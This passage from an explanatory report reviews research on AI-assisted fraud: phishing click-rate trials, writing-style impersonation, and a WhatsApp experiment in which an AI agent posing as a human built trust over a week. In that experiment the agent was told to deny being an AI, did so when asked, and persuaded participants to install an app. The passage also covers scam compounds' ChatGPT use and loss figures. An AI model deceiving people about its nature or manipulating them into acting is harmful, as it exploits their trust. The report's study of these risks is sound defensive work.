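Recruitment explains part of the difference. Heiding's 101 volunteers had signed up to receive emails in return for a $5 gift card or donation, while the Braunschweig employees were expecting phishing. The crude control email in the smaller trial had a 12% click rate, about two or three times the rate for generic emails in Braunschweig. If recruitment had the same effect on every kind of email, it would raise the AI system's 10% in Braunschweig to between 20% and 30%. This estimate is rough, since the 12% represents only three clicks, but it leaves much of the gap unexplained.

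Chance could account for some of the rest. Each group had about 25 people, and 13 of the 24 who received the human experts' email clicked. With so few people, the true click rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%, and the same is true of the AI emails. The two 54% results therefore do not show that the AI and the experts were equally good.

Heiding and colleagues also used stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their software could keep searching until it had enough material, while the Braunschweig system stopped after a fixed number of pages.

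The most important difference is that the human experts in the smaller trial wrote a single email for the whole group, while the human writer in Braunschweig researched each person separately. The single email offered a place on a research project at a well-known university, which suited an audience of students and researchers. The smaller trial therefore shows that an AI system can match one good email sent to a well-chosen group, but not that it can match an expert who studies each target. When Czybik's team tested this, the expert easily outperformed the AI, though the models were weaker.

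A formatting mistake makes the human result even harder to interpret. It turned the last few lines of 11 of the 24 emails into one long link. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 (38%) who got the email as intended. The researchers suggest that the large link may have been easier to notice, or that the mistake made the sender seem more human. The difference could be due to chance, but without the mistake the AI system might have had a higher click rate than the human.

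In a fourth group, people could correct the AI's research and wording before the emails went out. They spent an average of 2 minutes 41 seconds on each email they changed, and most of the corrections were a word or two. The click rate was 56%. A criminal would have little reason to pay for such checking, except perhaps when pursuing one very valuable target.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier trial by several of the same researchers, reported clicks from 30–44% of recipients for emails by GPT-4 and 69–79% for emails that people had designed using a set of rules for credible phishing. AI caught up with human experts in about a year, but much of the change came from the human result falling to 54%. Comparing each AI result with its own control group is more informative. GPT-4's emails drew about 1.6 times as many clicks as ordinary phishing in the earlier trial, and the AI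 emails in the later one drew 4.5 times as many. That is probably a real improvement, though better models were not the only cause, because the later system also researched each person individually.

### Which workplace details convince

After the trial, Heiding and colleagues asked participants why they had trusted or distrusted the email. About 40% of those who answered in the AI groups cited the personal details as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% in the human expert group and nobody in the control group. Francia and colleagues' survey of 180 US workers is more useful for finding out which details matter, because they added the details step by step.

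Each worker supplied facts about their job and then rated eight emails written by GPT-4o, two at each of four levels of detail. Each level after the first included the information from the levels before it.

| Information added | Convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| A coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

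The researchers fitted a straight trend through the four levels and estimated that, with each level, convincingness rose by 2.40 points and the odds of saying "open the link" rose by 28%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 31.9% corresponds to odds of about 0.47. Going from the lowest level to the highest takes three steps, which multiplies the odds by 1.28 × 1.28 × 1.28, or about 2.1. When the researchers compared the highest and lowest levels directly, without assuming a steady trend, the odds were 2.29 times as high at the highest level, with a range from 1.52 to 3.43.

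The share of people who would click rose by about a third, from 31.9% to 43.0%, which means the raw odds rose by a factor of 1.6, from 0.47 to 0.75. The researchers' estimates of a doubling in the odds are higher because they describe the change for a given person. Some participants were willing to open nearly every link and others almost none. Extra detail can hardly change either group's answers, so the average moves less than the answers of undecided people.

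The trend was also uneven. Adding the person's responsibilities to their name and job title made no difference to the share who would click. Only the highest level, which added a real coworker and a real project, was clearly different from the lowest.

How the email used the coworker seems to matter too. In 300 of the 358 emails at the highest level, GPT-4o invented a named sender who mentioned the coworker in passing, and 47.3% of participants said they would open the link in those emails. None of the emails pretended to come from the coworker. Subtracting the 300 from the total leaves 58 emails, of which about 12, or 21%, would have got a click. A familiar name may work best when it comes from somebody who appears to know that person. But GPT-4o chose the senders, so the two sets of emails may have differed in other ways, and 58 is a small sample.

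Details backfired when they did not match the recipient's work. A wrong detail is strong evidence that the sender does not know the workplace, and the recipient can check it quickly from memory. One participant rejected an email because it mentioned an events coordination team that did not exist. Vague details also failed, because they gave the recipient nothing to recognise. A real colleague would say which conference they meant, so an email about "the conference" looks like guesswork.

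The more details an email includes, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. If each had a 90% chance of being right, an email with four would be entirely correct only about two times in three. Participants in this survey supplied the facts themselves, so most of the mistakes presumably came from details GPT-4o invented around them. A criminal who relies on web searches would make more mistakes, so the benefit of extra detail is probably smaller in a real attack than in the survey.

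A suspicious request could put people off even when the email's details were convincing. Of 161 comments about what the email asked people to do, 76% were negative, and requests to confirm a password were a common reason for suspicion. Of 95 comments about offers of a benefit or reward, 76% were positive. Opinion on deadlines was split almost evenly. However, people might be less alert to a password request on a busy morning than they were in a survey about phishing.

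Among participants who said they would not open the link, more detail also reduced the share who would report the email, from 37% at the lowest level to 28% at the highest, and raised the share who would just delete it from 14% to 20%. An employee who deletes a phishing email is safe, but the security team does not learn that colleagues may have received one too.

### Imitating one person's writing

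Workers surveyed by Francia and colleagues mentioned an email's style as often as its relevance to their job. One found a message believable because it was casual, like most email in that office, and others distrusted stock phrases such as "I hope this finds you well". A generally suitable tone may not be enough for a criminal posing as a particular manager or supplier, because the recipient might know how that person writes.

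Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested how well AI models imitate the writing of 400 ordinary people. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, five samples of a person's writing and a summary of what to write next. Software for identifying authors scored the imitations as closer to the real person's writing in emails and news articles than in blogs and online forums, where people write more freely. Supplying more samples helped only a little. The email results are the relevant ones for company fraud, and they are less reassuring than the results for blogs and forums.

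Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models that were available in January 2026. Each model was given three product reviews by the same person, about 2,100 words in all, and wrote a review of a different type of product in that person's style. The researchers chose 100 reviewers for their consistent style. An imitation succeeded if a style-comparison program rated it similar enough to the originals to pass as the same person's work.

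Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Gemini succeeded largely by copying. It reused about 700 of the reviewers' sentences word for word, while the reviewers themselves had repeated 58 from one review to another. Instructions not to copy made hardly any difference. Copying is a poor way to learn a style, but it may be enough for fraud, because a short message could need only a manager's usual greeting, favourite phrase and sign-off, all copied from old emails.

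Both studies used software to judge the imitations, and it is much stricter than a busy colleague would be. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, had GPT-4o imitate the emails, text messages and social media posts of real people, and checked the results with six methods of the kind forensic linguists use. The imitations failed, and some of the methods rejected them even more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people, partly because GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the people it imitated.

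Human readers are easier to fool. Zeng and Nini cite studies in which people often failed to notice AI imitations, and they describe a man who murdered his wife in 2012 and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit, but linguists later saw that he used them differently within sentences.

The tests also covered only the simplest method, showing a model some examples and asking it to imitate them. A criminal with access to a whole mailbox could train a model on it, and Gupta and Ishihara cite research in which such training made personalised writing more accurate. They also cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which more elaborate attacks with open models fooled authorship software in up to 78% of attempts. The low success rates are therefore best read as results for a criminal who makes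 little effort.

The sender's writing style doesn't matter in most phishing. The Braunschweig employees had never heard of the apparent senders, so they had no known style to compare the emails with. Style matters more in business email compromise, where the clerk may have read hundreds of emails from the real supplier. But the tests with product reviews used texts of about 700 words, and a two-line payment request contains far less for a colleague or a forensic linguist to recognise.

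## The week-long WhatsApp experiment on trust

A criminal posing as a stranger doesn't have to copy anyone's writing style, but he may have to stay believable for weeks. Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could stay believable for seven days. Their experiment imitated the Line, the stage of a romance-baiting scam in which the criminal builds trust, and produced the compliance rates of 46% and 18% mentioned earlier. They published it in December 2025, together with their interviews of people from scam compounds.

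The 22 participants came from a university community and its wider networks. They were from 12 countries, and most had a bachelor's or master's degree. The researchers told them the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to chat on WhatsApp with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was the AI agent, but participants believed both were human. The chats were platonic and used only text.

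The researchers recruited the human partners from the first author's university. These partners had six hours of training and did the work as part of their normal duties. They and the agent followed the same broad plan, which the researchers took from scammers' playbooks and victims' chats. Conversations began with subjects such as food and hobbies and became more personal over the week. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Participants then rated both partners in a questionnaire before the researchers told them the truth.

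### Why a plain chatbot would fail

Most people would soon recognise a plain chatbot. It answers within seconds at any hour, usually in long, polished paragraphs. It writes only when somebody writes to it, so it would never ask on Thursday how Wednesday's job interview went. It cannot tell that a night has passed, and a long conversation can exceed the amount of text it can read at once. Developers also train commercial models to disclose that they are AI.

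The researchers built the agent from several parts to deal with these problems. A persona supplied a fixed life story, so that its answers about family or work stayed consistent from day to day. The male version was a freelance software engineer from Mumbai and the female version a social media consultant from Delhi, both in their early thirties. Daily summaries served as memory. Another part gave replies a human pace and the informal style of text messages, and kept the agent offline at night. The last part restarted lapsed chats, but only if a language model judged that the participant seemed open to talking more and had not said goodnight.

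Each morning, the software also gave the model its persona again and a plan for the day. The summaries and these daily instructions made the task easier than holding a week-long conversation without them, but a criminal could give a model the same help.

### What participants reported and did

Participants rated each partner from 1 to 5 on four short scales, and the researchers averaged these ratings into an overall score. The AI partner scored higher on all four scales.

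| Scale | Example of what it asked | Gap in the AI's favour | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Could you confide in this partner? | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Connection | Did you feel connected during the chats? | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | Would this partner keep a promise? | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Online trust | Were you comfortable sharing personal details? | 0.39 | 0.085 |
| Overall | Average of the four scales | 0.64 | 0.007 |

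The gap is the average difference between a participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The researchers label it *r*, which usually means a correlation, but the reported values match the p-values only if *r* is a standardised difference. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if people trusted both partners equally. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

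If the differences follow a bell curve, an overall gap of 0.64 means that about three in four participants trusted the AI partner more. Because there were only 22 participants, the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.2 (small) to 1.1 (very large).

The AI's advantage was clearest in emotional trust, or how participants felt about their partner. The gaps for reliableness and online trust could be due to chance. Testing four scales also makes a false positive more likely, and after a standard correction for this, only the emotional trust result remains significant. The online trust scale may have been a poor measure, because one of its three questions asked whether people expressed the same opinions on WhatsApp as in real life, which has little to do with either partner.

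Participants typically sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI partner. That is at least 2.3 times as many as the human partner received, though Gressel and colleagues describe it as nearly twice as many. Several participants praised the agent as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive". The extra contact may have produced some of the extra trust. Even so, the effect would help a criminal, since a human worker managing dozens of conversations cannot give each victim so much attention.

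### How strong the evidence is

The compliance rates of 46% and 18% come from ten people and four people. The true rates could be from about 27% to 65% for the AI and from 7% to 39% for the human partners. These ranges overlap, but every participant received both requests, so a better test counts the people who installed only one of the two apps. The researchers call the difference significant but give no p-value, and they do not report how many people installed both apps.

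The result depends on how many of the four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's. If all four did, the p-value is 0.03. If one refused the AI's app, it is 0.07, and if all four refused, it is 0.18. Outsiders cannot check this, because the materials that Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) describe in *USENIX Security '26 Artifact Appendix* cover only their tests of safety filters. The team withheld the agent's code because criminals could use it. The trust scores are therefore stronger evidence than the compliance rates.

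The two partners also recommended different apps under different pretexts, the human a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app. The AI had mentioned on the fifth day that it was helping a friend improve the app, so installing it two days later was a small favour to somebody the participant had come to like. Some participants may also have had more use for a productivity app.

Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew before the end, which the researchers attribute to lack of time or interest. People who found the chats dull may have been the first to leave, so those who stayed may have been unusually willing to do what a partner asked. Counting everyone who left as installing neither app lowers the installation rates to 31% and 13%. The withdrawals affected the comparison between the partners less than they affected the rates, because everyone who left had been talking to both.

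The human partners whom the agent outperformed were briefly trained university recruits, not professional scammers. Gressel and colleagues point out that the recruits lacked months of practice and the desperation of people in forced labour, and that a real syndicate would probably do better. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the agent would outperform an experienced scam worker.

The researchers also acknowledge that their sample was small and mainly from a university. They argue that these participants know more about technology than most victims, so the agent might deceive others more easily. But participants also had an unusual reason to trust their partners, who had introduced themselves as members of the study team. The agent also sent its request as a link, which the study's rules banned. Some participants may have installed the app because they trusted the university, and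 others may have refused because of the rule.

The researchers note that participants also had to keep chatting for 15 minutes a day. A real target can ignore the first message or stop replying on the second day. The experiment therefore cannot show how many strangers an agent could draw into a conversation.

A larger experiment supports the finding about emotional trust. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 students answered a series of questions online and read a partner's answers to the same questions. The partner's answers came from either real people or characters invented by PaLM 2, an older Google model. When the questions were personal and participants believed their partner was human, they rated their closeness to the AI at 4.48 on a nine-point scale, compared with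 3.85 for real people. With small talk, they felt closer to real people (4.33 compared with 3.82), though this difference could be due to chance.

Kleinert and colleagues had predicted that people would feel closer to humans. They think the AI did better on personal questions because its characters revealed more about themselves. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance, so good listening cannot explain the result, although it may have contributed in the WhatsApp experiment. The task took only 15 minutes, and the answers came from just six people and six AI characters.

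Participants also played a game in which they could give real money to their partner. Almost half gave the maximum, which left too little variation to compare the AI with the humans, so the researchers dropped the measure. Neither experiment therefore shows whether people would trust an AI with more money than they would a human.

### How suspicions arose and faded

Some participants in the WhatsApp experiment wondered whether their AI partner was human, usually because it had shown an implausibly wide range of knowledge. Nearly all of them decided that it was a person. One asked the agent whether it was using AI to write its answers, and it replied that it was typing between work projects. The participant believed this and later became convinced that the agent was a programmer who worked from home, missed his parents and wanted company.

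Asking the partner directly whether they are an AI is a weak check, since the researchers had told the model to deny it. Asking may also backfire, because a convincing answer gives a suspicious person a reason to stop checking.

The agent's mistakes did not reveal that it was an AI either. It sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, but participants accepted its apology for being forgetful. Someone who believes they are talking to a human will probably take a software memory failure for ordinary absent-mindedness.

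When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI and asked which, 20 of the 22 participants answered correctly, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues think the most likely explanation is hindsight bias, meaning that participants reinterpreted oddities they had earlier overlooked or explained away. Scam victims often describe the same experience.

Participants may instead have noticed real differences all along without considering that software could explain them. In that case, a question from a friend or a bank during the week might have exposed the agent. The experiment cannot show whether this happened, because the researchers asked participants only at the end.

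Participants also had an easier question to answer than a scam victim does. They had a real person for comparison and knew that exactly one partner was an AI, whereas a victim usually has one partner and no reason to think about AI. Turing tests, which measure whether people can tell an AI from a human, often give judges the same advantages. In the one described in *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), judges chatted with a person and an AI side by side for five minutes and had to pick the human.

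Recognising the AI would probably weaken the relationship without ending it. In Kleinert and colleagues' second experiment, participants felt less close to a partner labelled as an AI (3.72 points) than to one labelled as human (4.17), whether a human or an AI had written the answers. Their closeness to the AI-labelled partner still grew during the conversation.

A two-week trial reported in the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) suggests a similar limit. In it, 296 new students texted another student, chatted with an openly artificial chatbot friend or wrote a daily journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, although the chatbot expressed more empathy. The WhatsApp participants gave their AI partner higher scores on a scale that included feeling less lonely, but they thought it was human.

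### Memory and persona over longer periods

Romance-baiting scams often last for months. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that a week-long experiment cannot show whether an agent would keep a consistent persona for that long. They add that the agent might not have to, because senior staff take over once the victim trusts the persona.

Newer models still contradict themselves in long conversations. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) describes a test in which six models each took part in 100 interactive stories based on films, while another model checked for contradictions. GPT-5.2, the most consistent, had avoided contradictions in only 42% of its stories after 20 turns. Of the 600 stories, 3.5% reached the limit of 100 turns. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better.

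According to *When Stories Evolve* (2026), a ten-step test would have missed 56% of the contradictions that a group of leading models had produced by step 20. Mistakes about time were the most common, and they could be awkward in a supposed relationship, where people expect each other to remember when a trip or a hospital appointment is due.

Memory software only partly solves the problem. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) gives results for two systems, A-Mem and SimpleMem, that store and retrieve information from earlier conversations. They scored 46% to 47% on one set of questions about long chat histories and 29% to 34% on another. The questions covered when events had happened and which facts had since changed, among other things, and both matter in keeping up a friendship.

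A model can also lose its character while remembering the facts. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play fictional characters for more than 100 rounds of conversation. The models gradually lost the characters' knowledge and style and went back to sounding like ordinary AI assistants. Every conversation fitted within the text the model could read, so running out of space was not the cause. The characters faded more when users asked for practical help, such as a travel plan, than when users asked the characters about themselves. *OSPD* (2026) reports similar problems with newer methods of keeping a model in character. Every method tested deteriorated faster after 60 turns, and models sometimes contradicted what they had written more than 40 turns earlier.

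Some kinds of drift would not bother a criminal, because they would make an agent posing as a person seem more convincing. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined long programming sessions and found that 17 of 23 models moved noticeably away from their usual manner. One, for example, named a favourite programming language, when it would normally explain that it has no preferences.

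In the tests described in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models drifted furthest from their usual assistant character when users discussed emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI. They stayed close to it when helping with programming or writing. An AI agent might therefore be less likely to sound like an assistant in a romance-baiting scam than in business correspondence. But the test conversations lasted at most 15 turns, and a model that stops sounding like an assistant may still forget the life story a criminal has given it.

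These tests probably judge inconsistency more harshly than a real victim would. An automated checker counts every contradiction, while the WhatsApp participants forgave a forgotten name. The WhatsApp agent was also given its persona again each morning. Ding and colleagues found that one short reminder of the intended role restored the usual manner of nearly every model they measured, while condensing the earlier conversation did not reliably do so. A daily reminder would probably slow an agent's drift out of character, but it could not recover a detail that the summaries had left out.

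Nobody knows how long an AI agent could keep up an impersonation before the other person noticed. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a proposal for research on AI copies of real people, reports no published study in which judges talked to such a copy for weeks or months to see when they would detect it. Long-term users of AI companions often complain about lapses in memory and continuity, but they know they are talking to software, as did the participants in the eight-week study of covert persuasion.

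Trust might also keep growing after the first week, which would make a victim more forgiving. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people felt closer to a chatbot and told it more about themselves over successive sessions, in every version tested.

Simulated victims cannot fill the gap. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models play both scammer and victim in 18,648 conversations of up to ten turns. The scam succeeded in about 5% of them, compared with 61% in the simulated marketplace fraud described earlier. Evidently, the kind of scam and the instructions given to the simulated victim can change the result greatly. Yuan and colleagues warn that their figure does not estimate real success rates.

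### What a friendly chat shows about business

The WhatsApp experiment is most relevant to fraud by a new professional contact, such as a supposed recruiter or fellow specialist, whom the victim knows only through messages. Both AI personas had professional jobs, and each claimed to have helped improve the app that the final request was about. A week of friendly messages might well persuade somebody to open a file or try some software for such a contact.

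With an established supplier, by contrast, a customer mainly needs to know whether the goods will arrive and the invoice is correct. The reliableness scale comes closest to measuring this kind of trust, and the AI's advantage on it could have been due to chance. A customer can also look at years of deliveries, whereas participants had to guess whether somebody they had never met would keep a promise, with no opportunity to test it.

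Business conversation also gives an AI fewer chances to build closeness. People discuss prices and delivery dates more often than their personal lives, and Kleinert and colleagues found no advantage for the AI in small talk. The practical requests that weakened the characters in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' tests are a large part of office work. That weakening may matter less when the character is a polite sales manager, since an ordinary AI assistant already sounds rather like one.

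Mistakes matter more in business. A friend may laugh about a forgotten name, but a buyer who receives two different prices will check the earlier emails. *OSPD* also describes models confidently inventing answers when a character should know something that isn't in its profile. A customer who knows the product may spot an invented technical detail immediately.

Business requests also tend to arrive in pieces, with the quantity in one message and a changed delivery date in another. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that models performed 39% worse on average when users revealed a task gradually instead of all at once. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, reported that leading models still had this weakness, although their training method largely removed it from smaller models.

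Long-running commercial work is harder still. In *MerchantBench*, eight models ran a simulated online shop for a year, and the best set-up finished with 27.3% of the assets that human participants had on average. But a criminal only has to sound like a supplier until the payment goes through.

The app request also involved none of the controls that apply to company payments. Participants could install the app for free and without asking anyone. An employee who likes and trusts a new contact may still need a payment approved by a manager, who has not developed the same trust through a week of chatting.

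## How scam compounds use language models, and what loss figures show

The WhatsApp experiment tested what an AI agent could do for a scammer. Gressel and colleagues interviewed people from scam compounds to find out how scammers were using AI in practice. These compounds are sites in Southeast Asia where crime syndicates house and control the staff who run romance-baiting scams. The team identified more than 500 suspected compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines.

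### Who does the work

Of the 145 insiders interviewed between 2022 and 2025, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and spoke only to people who were physically safe and well enough to take part. They took notes instead of recording, and have not published the interviews.

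Interviewing people who got out of the compounds is a sensible way to study a hidden workforce, but it cannot show how common a practice is across the industry. Several interviewees may have worked at the same site, and those who got out may differ from those still inside.

The same caution applies to the study's best-known figure, that 87% of scam labour consists of conversation, because it comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. Trafficking victims sketched the floor plans, and personnel staff confirmed the headcount. About 260 people handled first contact (the Hook) and trust-building (the Line). The remaining 13% managed the operation, extracted and laundered the money, and ran the technology. Insiders from other compounds described the same split between junior and senior staff, but the exact percentage may vary.

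Most of the conversation followed a script. Workers had playbooks and strict quotas, and one Malaysian survivor described being trained to give the target "emotional value", then copying and pasting prepared dialogue. The syndicates could therefore use unskilled staff before language models arrived. A model that drafts replies fits easily into this routine, but it replaces scripts that already worked.

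### What workers used ChatGPT for

The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed after that reported daily use of ChatGPT in their operations. The researchers called a practice "routine" if at least 75% of the 34 described it, and "emerging" if fewer than 35% did.

| Practice | How common |
|---|---|
| Rewriting a rough draft in a suitable tone, such as that of a wealthy professional | Routine |
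| Translating messages | Routine |
| Drafting a reply from the victim's earlier messages | Routine |
| Swapping faces in short video calls to "prove" an identity | Routine |
| Writing many versions of the first message | Emerging |
| Sharing collections of instructions that had worked well | Emerging |
| Drafting replies to several victims at once | Emerging |

For routine text tasks, a worker still read the victim's message, pasted text into ChatGPT and copied the answer back. An AI specialist at one syndicate said of language models, "It saves us time and makes our scripts more convincing." The emerging practices would change the business more, because they let each worker handle more people.

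The 34 out of 34 result is a count of people rather than messages, so an operation that used ChatGPT to tidy up a few sentences a day would count the same as one that used it for every reply. The interviews also don't compare earnings before and after adopting language models, so they cannot confirm the specialist's claim that the scripts became more convincing.

Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government. As a result, these groups depended on an American company that could read their requests and close their accounts.

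### Why people still did the talking

Insiders said syndicates had not automated the whole conversation mainly because using trafficked workers cost less than paying an AI company for every message an agent sent. Compounds also recover some of their labour costs by charging workers inflated prices and trapping them in debt, and one insider described a charge for "breathing seaside air".

Gressel and colleagues give no figures for either cost, and the comparison may already be out of date. Czybik and colleagues rented a graphics card for about $2 an hour to run their phishing system, and such a card can handle many conversations a day. But the small models it runs write less well than ChatGPT, and a syndicate would need engineers to build and maintain the agent.

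Cost matters less in the Sinker stage, which is short and where one mistake can waste weeks of work. The person handling it must respond to the victim's resistance while coordinating with whoever controls the fake trading platform. The researchers expect people to keep this job even if software takes over the earlier stages.

They also consider full automation inevitable in the long run, because prices are falling, rivals will copy whatever makes money, and police are raiding compounds. The raids are the most persuasive reason, since AI agents, unlike workers, don't need housing and can't escape and talk to the police. But a syndicate that is already very profitable has little reason to risk switching to new software until raids or rivals force it to. At the time of the interviews, nobody had told the researchers of a compound that had fully automated the Line.

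### What AI companies have found

Reports by AI companies are more recent than the interviews and largely consistent with them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that very likely originated in Cambodia and probably operated in or around Poipet, a city known for scam compounds. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. The network used ChatGPT to create false identities, write and translate messages, and produce images of forged passports, legal notices and a cryptocurrency trading screen.

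The network ran several frauds at once. Some workers used dating profiles to lead victims towards cryptocurrency or gold investments, while others posed as police demanding fines or as gambling sites offering bonuses. Some users kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape. The workers' messages suggest that the network contacted hundreds of people and that some lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses.

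OpenAI's earlier reports also describe job fraud. The June issue of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) includes a likely task scam from Cambodia. In a task scam, the criminal offers pay for simple online work, then demands deposits before releasing the supposed earnings. *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria and used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and impersonation.

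According to OpenAI's October 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a Cambodian crime network was trying to make its existing work faster and more accurate with AI, and had not developed new methods based on it. This matches what the insiders said about polishing and translation.

Some scams also show signs of more automation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its staff wrote some messages with ChatGPT and left others to an automated chatbot. Anthropic (2025) had already reported a romance scam bot that ran on AI models. Both cases go further than copying and pasting, but neither shows that software can carry a scam through to the payment.

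These reports cannot show how common such systems are, because companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users. Anthropic says the report's cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse, so a compound that used Claude only to correct its grammar would be less likely to appear.

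Each company also sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI acknowledges in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that criminals combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several models for different parts of the work. A company may therefore see a translated love letter without seeing the payment that followed.

Two of Anthropic's cases from outside romance fraud show how misuse can escape a provider's view. In one, intruders stole a business's access to an AI service and used it for about three weeks, so their requests came through a legitimate customer's account. In the other, a developer used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The system then ran on local models, so closing the developer's account did not stop it. A syndicate with good engineers could build a scam agent in the same way.

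### What the FBI counts as AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) includes the first official American total for fraud involving AI. IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, linked AI to 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, out of about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in total losses.

| Type of fraud | All losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
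| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and other false relationships | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Most romance-baiting losses probably fall under investment fraud, because IC3 assigns each complaint only one type. The breakdown is also incomplete. The AI-related complaints listed by type total only about 13,500, although they account for almost 90% of the losses.

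The FBI's IC3 labels a complaint "AI related" if it refers to artificial intelligence. *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), a news story from the television station KTVU, called these frauds "AI-enabled", a stronger claim than that definition supports. A complaint about a fake "AI trading robot" could count even if people had written every message. When a criminal did use AI, the whole loss counts, even if AI only corrected the scam's spelling.

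The definition also misses much of criminals' AI use, because victims seldom know how a message was written. They may notice a strange video of a celebrity recommending an investment, but they can't tell that a worker translated a message with ChatGPT or that software chose them as a target. Nearly all the WhatsApp participants who became suspicious still decided that their AI partner was human. An accounts clerk who pays a false invoice has even less reason to mention AI, so the 1% figure for business email compromise is weak evidence that criminals rarely use AI in that type of fraud.

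The FBI points out that total investment losses were far higher than the AI-related ones, and takes this as proof that many victims do not realise AI was involved. That is very likely true, but the gap does not prove it, because the figures would be the same if most investment scams used no AI.

The interviews suggest that the amount lost to AI-assisted fraud is very uncertain. Victims reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, which the FBI attributes largely to Southeast Asian groups using forced labour. If nearly all those groups use ChatGPT every day, as the 34 insiders did, AI played some part in most of those losses. The FBI's figure for all AI-related investment fraud is less than a tenth of the $7.2 billion. Even the higher number would not measure losses caused by AI, because the same groups were stealing large sums before they had it.

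AI-related complaints involved an average loss of about $39,900, compared with $20,700 for all complaints. Investment fraud, which involves very large losses, makes up a much larger share of the AI-related complaints, so the difference does not mean that AI doubles what a victim loses. Without the complaints listed as investment fraud, the averages are close, at about $14,500 and $13,100.

IC3 did not use the AI label in earlier years, so there is no trend to examine. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion from 2024 to 2025. Even if AI caused all $893 million of the labelled losses, and caused none in 2024, it would account for only about a fifth of the increase. The true share could be larger if victims failed to notice that AI was used.

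### Why British losses moved in opposite directions

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banking industry's trade association, classifies frauds by the story the criminal told and how the victim paid, but not by whether AI was used. Its figures come from banks and other payment firms, so they do not depend on victims reporting the fraud to the police. The following losses are from frauds in which victims sent the money themselves.

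| Year | Investment | Romance | Invoice | Chief executive impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £171.7m | £30.9m | £56.7m | £12.7m |
| 2022 | £114.1m | £31.3m | £49.5m | £13.4m |
| 2023 | £107.8m | £36.5m | £50.3m | £11.6m |
| 2024 | £158.1m | £31.8m | £43.1m | £11.9m |
| 2025 | £221.5m | £39.2m | £41.3m | £5.6m |

Investment and romance losses reached record highs in 2025, while invoice fraud fell to a record low and chief executive impersonation fell by more than half. This is roughly what we would expect if AI mainly helped with frauds that need long conversations, but the banks' defences would produce the same pattern. Banks can warn customers when the name on an account does not match the supplier's, which helps against false invoices, but such a warning does little for somebody who trusts the fake investment firm they chose.

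The timing of the losses is not clear evidence of AI's involvement either. Investment losses were already high in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and were lower in 2023, its first full year. They then doubled in two years. UK Finance says victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise they have been defrauded, so many of the cases recorded in 2025 began earlier. It says false advertisements and social media posts are driving investment scams, and AI may or may not have produced those.

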